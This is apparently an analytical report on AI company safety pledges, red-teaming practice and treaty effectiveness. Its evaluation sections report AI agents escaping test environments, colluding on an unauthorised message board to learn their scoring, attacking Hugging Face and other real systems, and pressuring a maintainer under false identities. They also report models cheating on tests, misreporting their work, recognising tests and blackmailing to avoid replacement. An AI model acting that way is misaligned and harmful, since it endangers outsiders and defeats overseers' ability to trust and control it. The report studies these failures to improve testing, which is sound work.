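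The Future of Life Institute published the newest broad scorecard in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28, which is listed as a C in one part of the index and a C+ in another, and Google DeepMind scored 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index covers some conduct as well as promises, but the institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and only five of the nine answered its survey. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though it left the grading to the panel. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the method did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

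The index also lists Anthropic and Meta as having most of the measures in their frameworks fully in operation two years after Seoul, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on theirs. Anthropic's entry is based on its own survey answer.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic developed the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with help from METR. The company promised to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate, which could have been one of the most costly promises for an AI company to keep.

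The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of the policy's capability thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, it therefore launched the model with stronger protection against theft of the weights and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. This is the clearest case in which a company's own framework appears to have changed how it released a model, and it happened before California passed its law and the EU published its code. Anthropic gave up relatively little, however, since the safeguards allowed the launch to go ahead.

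In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from version 3.0 of its policy. The Future of Life Institute's expert panel describes the replacement as a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic cited collective action problems, arguing that if it stopped and its rivals did not, it would lose ground and the dangerous models would arrive anyway. This argument has more force for Anthropic than for the leading country in Gan's model, because a company's rivals may be only weeks behind.

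Critics replied that the promise was useful because it did not depend on anyone else. METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. The director warned that without binary thresholds, danger might grow so gradually that nobody would see a point at which to stop. One member of the institute's panel judged that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

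If four companies each promise to pause only if the other three do, all four can keep developing a dangerous model without breaking their word. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause commitments, in some cases by taking competitors' actions into account. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. Neither specified what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, complained that companies acknowledge the risks of superintelligence but keep racing, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

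Whether Anthropic broke a pledge depends on which pledge is meant. A company may revise its own policy, and the Seoul commitments allow changes if the company publishes them with its reasons. But the signatories also promised, with no exception for competitors, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A policy of considering a pause is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic would clearly break it only by developing a model that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards.

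Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, which is arguably better than breaking it in secret because outsiders could see the change and object to it. They could do little more, and Anthropic's overall grade from the institute was a C+ both before and after the change. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since 2023, so anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to it must first establish which version applied.

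Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed their own bans on military uses of their models, according to the institute, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The training pauses of 2026

A few months after these retreats, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to attack and strengthen its own research systems and to expand its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and says it restarted the run on 28 August. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said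 it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

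OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and it estimated that the expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

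The incidents themselves are the best-supported explanation for the pauses. OpenAI's August announcement followed the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, and its September pause followed the research model's escape. OpenAI spent both pauses repairing the weaknesses involved. A company has selfish reasons to do this, because a model that can break out of a test environment also threatens the company's own systems and could expose it to lawsuits.

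OpenAI's safety framework also had some influence on how the company controlled its Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded from early evidence that Astra might reach Critical, the framework's highest level of cyber capability. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all uses of Astra that involve tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Without a framework, the company might have had no agreed way to decide which models needed these controls.

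But binding promises to pause cannot explain what happened, because both companies had already weakened theirs. Anthropic stopped work within about six months of dropping its promise. This suggests that companies will sometimes pause without a pledge, at least when the pause is brief and follows an embarrassing failure. Earlier pledges might still have helped indirectly, by leading companies to hire safety staff and build the monitoring that made a pause practical.

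Publicity and fear of regulation are harder to separate from companies' other reasons for keeping their pledges. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it could not have expected to keep the problem quiet. AI company employees had published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter in late July. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A large developer that followed its framework in August 2026 was therefore not keeping a purely voluntary pledge, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

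A law that fines companies for breaking their promises could encourage them to promise less. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause within two months of California's law taking effect. The company cited competition as its reason, and the timing may be a coincidence.

### What would show that pledges change conduct

Researchers could start by repeating Wang and colleagues' scoring, adding documents from before the companies signed and AI companies that never signed. They could then compare how much signers and non-signers improved, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. Because companies joined on three different dates, researchers could also check whether each set of signers improved soon after its own date and not before. If so, the pledge would be a more likely cause than a general change in the industry.

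That comparison would still measure only what companies publish. Measuring conduct requires dated internal records that show, for example, when a company restricted access to its model weights or how many days testers had before a release. The auditors due under the White House Accord could collect these. If an auditor began before the companies adopted their minimum standards, the first audit could record their existing practices, and a second a year later would show what had changed. Without the first audit, a company could present practices it already had as the result of the Accord.

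Anthropic's change of policy offers another test. METR's staff at the company could compare how often managers delayed a training run because the safeguards were not ready, and how much time they gave safety teams, before and after the promise was dropped in February 2026. If nothing changed, the promise probably had little effect, or the company still behaves as though it applies. The comparison would need to allow for the fact that the later models were more capable and called for more caution.

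Records from the 2026 pauses could help distinguish between their possible causes. OpenAI's safety framework deserves some of the credit if staff invoked it in writing before anyone outside the company knew about an incident, and less if they mainly discussed lawsuits, customers or Congress. Google, Meta and xAI also had frameworks and faced the same laws and public mood. If they carried on training comparable models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own incidents would better explain the pauses.

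The clearest test would be a company that finds a model over its threshold, lacks an adequate safeguard, and withholds the model for months while a rival gains an advantage, even though no incident or legal order requires it to. If an outside evaluator confirmed one such decision, it would be better evidence for pledges than any of the scorecards. Proof that a company crossed its own threshold and proceeded without the safeguards it had promised would be equally strong evidence against them. Both kinds of evidence depend on someone outside the company being able to test its unreleased models.

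## What red-teaming finds, what it misses and who must act on it

Even a tester with full access to a model can only report findings, and someone else has to decide what to do about them. US agencies have run adversarial tests of nuclear plants, airports and military plans for decades, and the findings have had very different consequences.

### Who had to act in older fields

In US nuclear security, the regulator tests plants with mock attacks and can make operators fix the weaknesses it finds. David Orrick, who managed the attacks for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1990s, reported that they had exposed significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants, even though operators knew months ahead that the attackers were coming. The plants had to correct those weaknesses, but nothing obliged the NRC to keep testing. In 1998 its staff ended the programme to save money, and the agency restored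 it only after Orrick objected and the press covered the story.

Airport screening had no such duty to repair. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general can recommend changes but cannot impose them. In 2015 the inspector general's undercover investigators tried to carry fake explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints, and ABC News reported that they succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. The department's secretary removed the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training for screeners. After another round of covert tests in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. The two rounds may have used different methods, so the figures are a rough guide to progress at best, but most attempts apparently still succeeded.

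The US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million war game, to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red force, which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. Early in the game his forces sank 16 American ships. The controllers restored the ships, restarted the game and then restricted what the red force could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The officers in charge replied that thousands of troops were waiting to begin live exercises and that they had other questions to study in the game. These were fair reasons to restart the game but weaker reasons to restrict the red force. The command conceded in its own report that the restrictions had left the ending scripted.

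All three red teams found serious weaknesses, but only the nuclear operators had to correct them. American AI developers are usually closer to the Joint Forces Command's position, since they set the terms of most pre-release tests and decide whether a bad result matters.

### What AI tests have found

Developers do fix faults when the repair is cheap and their own customers are at risk. In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses other tools for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws and changed its mind only after more work, so a shorter test might have left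 that mistake uncorrected. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws.

Safeguards against misuse have also improved. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the protections of every system it tested. But its red-teamers took longer to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got through, the company also monitors accounts.

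AISI measures hacking ability on simulated computer networks. In "The Last Ones", an AI agent must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on industrial control systems. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, has stronger defences and no planted route in.

| Model | Test network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
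| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 in AISI's first account, 3 of 10 in a later one |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

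Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it often got far in its failed attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a similar score of 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to rank the two models, because with three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 65%.

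The simulated network had no defenders, and the agents paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Sceptics and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and that no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release. The two companies had similar results but made opposite decisions about release because no shared rule required a particular response to a given score.

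AISI tried to keep ahead by building the Zero Energy test over five months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. When AISI published the results on 1 December, both Astra models had solved it in every completed run. The version AISI tested had no safeguards against hacking, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other reasons for caution, such as the fact that no security staff were there to respond. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks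 by themselves.

AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra did not always stay within its instructions. Before the model's release, AISI gave it a simulated security task with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets beyond them. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

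OpenAI says its own alignment tests show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In 54,218 simulated tasks, reviewers or monitoring tools flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, according to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol in most work and worse during a difficult hacking task, when breaking the rules is the easiest way to succeed. A customer who uses Astra to write code would care more about OpenAI's figures, and a company that runs it in security tests should care more about AISI's.

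OpenAI released Astra with its usual safeguards, which AISI says are designed to block this behaviour. AISI added that companies may also need to isolate and monitor the model, but it had no power to require either.

### A release that a test stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its tests found that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Jain also described an improvement in "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard.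 Making the model more persistent may also have led to more unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI had a finished product and a launch date but withheld the product because of how the model behaved, which is good evidence that a test can change a release. But the company ran the tests, set the standard for passing and made the decision itself. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal*'s original report did not identify those evaluations, so outsiders cannot repeat them or apply the same standard to another model.

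GPT-6.1's successor is a reason to want that standard made public. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to the OpenAI document quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that would settle this.

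The decision was also less of a burden on OpenAI than a long pause would have been, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and had a replacement about seven weeks later. A test that required a company to withdraw its main product would put much more strain on the people who run it.

### What a clean result is worth

A red team that breaks into a system proves that it can be done, but a failure to break in is harder to interpret. If attacks are independent and equally likely to succeed, 100 failures in a row show that the true success rate is below about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures, that limit falls to about 1%.

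If testers see no successes, the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper bound on the true success rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a success, that bound is about 1%, or 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. The true rate might be far lower or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show it. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a success, which is out of reach for any test that needs a human expert or hours of computing.

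Even the 1% bound holds only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and attackers have good reason to try different ones. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 10 attempts at each of 30 kinds of attack, and one kind works 20% of the time while the others never work. The average success rate is then 0.7%, but there is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that all ten attempts of the kind that works will fail and the testers will record no successes. If the testers never think of that kind of attack, they will never record a success. An attacker who finds it will succeed one time in five and can tell others how.

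Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can use the same technique to strengthen their safeguards.

Repeating similar attacks provides less information than running the same number of independent trials. Three hundred small variations on one request may all fail because a single filter blocks them, and all succeed once someone finds a way round it. Runs of AI agents can also influence one another. In one AISI exercise in July 2026, an agent left instructions and accounts on the public internet that later agents found and used, so AISI could not count each run as a separate trial.

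Finally, the bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested. AISI saw no completed out-of-scope attacks from GPT-5.5, but that result would have been a poor predictor of Astra's 29.2%. A new version can also be worse than the last in some respects. OpenAI reported that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in the GPT-6.2 models, and it adjusted them in response. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

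### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks future Astra models will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence points in that direction but does not support so strong a prediction.

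Evaluation awareness can make a large test much less informative. Suppose a model recognises 270 of 300 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 30 trials show how it would behave in ordinary use. If it behaves perfectly in those too, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 10%, not the 1% that testers would calculate from all 300. The testers may be unable to tell which 30 trials to count.

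Tests can also err in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack a target believing that nobody will suffer. AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its September result on Astra. More realistic tests would help with both problems, but they are difficult to build. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

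Cheating is a separate problem, because a model that cheats may appear to have an ability it lacks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts as cheating any shortcut that falls outside a task's scope or breaks its rules. All five models AISI examined tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

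When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore checks transcripts by hand and with an automated monitor before it publishes a capability result. CAISI has built a similar tool to search its past evaluations.

A test's result can depend on how testers score cheating. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if successful cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If a safety framework required stronger safeguards above 100 hours, a developer could honestly conclude either that the safeguards were required or that they were not, depending on a scoring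 rule that the framework may never have mentioned. METR rightly did not consider the figures robust, but a developer about to launch a model still has to decide whether it needs stronger safeguards.

### Too little time and too little control

Several of these problems get worse when testers are rushed. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess some recent models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to check for cheating. A small computing budget has a similar effect. Mythos Preview was still making progress on AISI's networks when its runs reached their limit, so AISI expects it could have done better.

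A developer can also influence how the public learns of a finding. It usually publishes its system card on launch day, when most journalists and customers are paying attention. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on tests by AISI and Apollo Research, but OpenAI wrote the card and chose its emphasis. On 28 September, 25 days after the card came out, AISI published its own account of Astra's out-of-scope attacks. AISI, a government body, has its own platform, while a private evaluator may need the developer's approval to publish work done before release.

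Despite this control, OpenAI's cards report some bad results, including rising evaluation awareness and weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which a company seeking only good publicity would omit. But readers cannot tell which other results, if any, the company left out.

### When the tests harmed outsiders

In July 2026 a test caused the kind of harm it was meant to help prevent. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them, so this was also cheating, on a much larger scale than AISI had described.

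The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the breach and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the test, established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but ran into the models' safeguards and turned to a Chinese open model. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told his staff to "remember this moment as the first true AI safety incident".

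Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. The Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. On 4 August, AISI and Irregular, a private testing firm, reported more cases involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

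The best-documented case is AISI's. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a single hacking challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

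AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out the most the models could do. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the result was "entirely unsurprising" given those conditions. AISI acknowledges that its set-up contributed. It had also had a warning from an earlier test, which it described on 21 July, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. It tightened security after that test, but agents in the new exercise still had open internet access on 25 July. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, yet it says it was too slow to revisit its judgement about this risk as the models improved.

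The incidents changed how testers work. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It has also begun checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, with more attention to the riskier evaluations. AISI ran all of its Zero Energy tests without internet access, so the new policy had some effect by December.

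Monitoring helps only if someone responds in time. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert on 28 July. On 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot, the company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint. The incident led to OpenAI's second training pause.

Safer tests may also be less informative. An agent without internet access cannot look up a tool as a real attacker would, and it may more easily tell that the network is artificial. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic with finer controls over which outside services an agent can reach. This seems better than open access or none, but each permitted connection is another route the agent could use to escape the test environment.

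### How to find out what a test is worth

In one Anthropic study, models in a fictional company blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. Critics objected that the scenario had pushed the models into it. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had closed off other options, but that a model could always accept its replacement. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had always made clear that this was a stress test and did not represent normal use. Engineers also test bridges with extreme loads, but they can estimate how often such loads will occur. Nobody can yet say how often a deployed model will meet a situation like the one in the study.

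The July incidents strengthen the testers' case. Agents had already deceived and attacked real targets, so similar behaviour in AISI's later simulation was harder to dismiss as a product of test conditions. AISI used information from earlier incidents to design the simulation and believes it can extend this method considerably, but accepts that it will not reveal kinds of failure nobody has seen before.

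Planting faults in models would directly measure what testers miss. A developer could secretly train several models to hide an ability or break a rule in specific circumstances, mix them with ordinary models and see how many the testers identify. AISI ran such an exercise in 2025 to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. A red team that finds 18 of 20 planted faults deserves more trust when it reports no faults in a real model than a team that finds only six. Faults that arise naturally may still be harder to find than planted ones.

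Two teams working separately could also estimate how many faults remain. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it seems to catch about half of all faults, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25 different faults, so about five are probably still unknown. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low when some faults are hard for both teams to find, which is likely if they use the same tools. The teams should therefore be as different as possible.

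The most useful check would compare test results with what happens after release. OpenAI already tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its staff's coding work with a new model. If it published these forecasts before launch, an outside evaluator could compare them with OpenAI's monitoring records some months later. If the forecast were one serious violation in 2,000 tasks, a later count of one in 1,800 would be good evidence for the method. A count of one in 100 would suggest that the model had recognised the simulation or that customers used it differently from staff. Someone would need to check the records by hand, because a model that hides its conduct in a test may also hide it in use.

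None of these methods measures whether anyone acts on the findings. To track that, evaluators could publish a list of serious faults, showing when the developer learned of each one, what it did in response and whether an outsider confirmed the repair. They would have to withhold some details until the fault was fixed. Their contracts would also need to give them the right to publish the list, since a developer that released a model despite a serious finding would have the strongest reason to keep that finding off it.

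## The measured effect of treaties

Researchers estimate a treaty's effect by comparing states that joined with states that did not, or the same states before and after joining. They cannot rerun history without the treaty, whereas testers can plant faults in a model to measure how many they miss. The largest review of such comparisons found discouraging results for most kinds of treaty, but the most careful statistical study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) found encouraging ones.

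### What the largest review measured

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated the effects of treaties statistically. They pooled 199 estimates from 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties. They call the 82 studies "higher-quality", but Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, described them in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* as the studies that reported their results in enough detail to combine. The amount of detail a study reports does not reliably show how well it was done.

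The treaty counts in the table come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Treaties pooled | Treaties with enforcement | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant intended effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No significant intended effect in any of the four areas |

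Only some of the 28 treaties in the last row are therefore security treaties. The ones Down To Earth names from that row all concern human rights, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the Convention Against Torture. The review also covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out the missile agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are among the closest precedents for an AI agreement between the United States and China.

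The studies measured different things, from trade flows to torture, so the researchers had to put the results on a common scale. They first recorded whether each outcome had moved in the direction the treaty intended or the opposite one. They then converted the results into Z-statistics, according to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. By convention, an effect is statistically significant if its Z-statistic is above about 2.

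A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large or valuable it is. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly risk of some event from 2% to 1%. With 1,000 country-years of data (one country observed for one year) for members and 1,000 for non-members, the Z-statistic would be about 1.8, and the effect would not count as significant. With 4,000 country-years each, it would be about 3.7. Trade researchers can observe thousands of flows between pairs of countries every year, while very few countries have ever tried to build a nuclear weapon. Equally effective treaties in the two fields could therefore have very different Z-statistics.

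Poirier and Hoffman partly accept this point, writing that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or been "insufficiently studied" to show a benefit. This claim is more cautious than either publication's title, and the evidence supports it better. The review gives a reason not to assume that an arms control treaty works just because states have signed it, but it does not show that such treaties fail.

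### What the review found about enforcement

Poirier and Hoffman compared four features a treaty might include: enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion), complaint procedures, oversight, and transparency (the sharing of information). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. They conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

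People who want a strict AI treaty can cite this advice, but it rests on only two treaties, however many studies examined them. The comparison left out trade and finance treaties, and of the 33 that remained, only those two had enforcement. Both were environmental, so the review has no direct evidence on whether enforcement makes arms control work better.

The two environmental treaties may also have succeeded for other reasons. Governments accept fines more readily when they expect to comply, so a treaty can include strict penalties when compliance costs little. Enforcement would then reflect how easy the problem was as much as it contributed to success.

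The definition of enforcement also matters. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed considering both measures written into a treaty and measures that states use to encourage compliance, such as "naming and shaming". The published counts cover mechanisms in the treaties themselves. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the NPT has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but that states have responded to suspected violations with sanctions and even air strikes. A review that counts only mechanisms in the treaty text would miss these penalties.

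The same difficulty affects the finding that oversight and transparency made no difference. When a government tortures its own citizens, other governments often have little at stake and may ignore reports of it. A secret bomb programme threatens neighbouring countries, so they have a strong reason to act on a report of one. Oversight could therefore fail in human rights and still work in arms control. An AI treaty would resemble arms control in this respect if its members believed that a violator's models endangered them.

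Some of the human rights results are also strange enough to suggest selection effects. Poirier and Hoffman report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which has nothing to do with children, was associated with less. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. According to Down To Earth, one study of the Convention Against Torture found that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, but another linked membership to more torture.

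Two of the review's other results bear on how to design an AI treaty, though neither is strong. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also seemed to shrink as the number of negotiating countries grew, perhaps because a large group has to weaken the terms until everyone accepts them. This favours starting an AI treaty with a few states that have frontier developers. But economic organisations mostly negotiate about trade and finance, so the subject may explain their success better than the number of countries negotiating.

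The review also found larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may influence governments. Another possibility is that governments sign when they have already begun to change course.

### Thirteen studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty give it some of the credit. Sceptics reply that the treaty does not constrain its members, because most countries that join do not want nuclear weapons anyway. The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome cannot settle this dispute, since the forecast may have been too high even without the treaty.

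CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* summarises 13 earlier statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among the treaty's members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

This result would be surprising if membership and proliferation were unrelated, even though it may look like a tie. Chance alone would produce a significant result in the treaty's favour in about one study in 40, so 13 independent studies would probably include none. If there were a real relationship and each study had an even chance of detecting it, about six or seven would detect it. However, the 13 studies are not independent, because they examine many of the same countries and years, and they could share the same selection bias.

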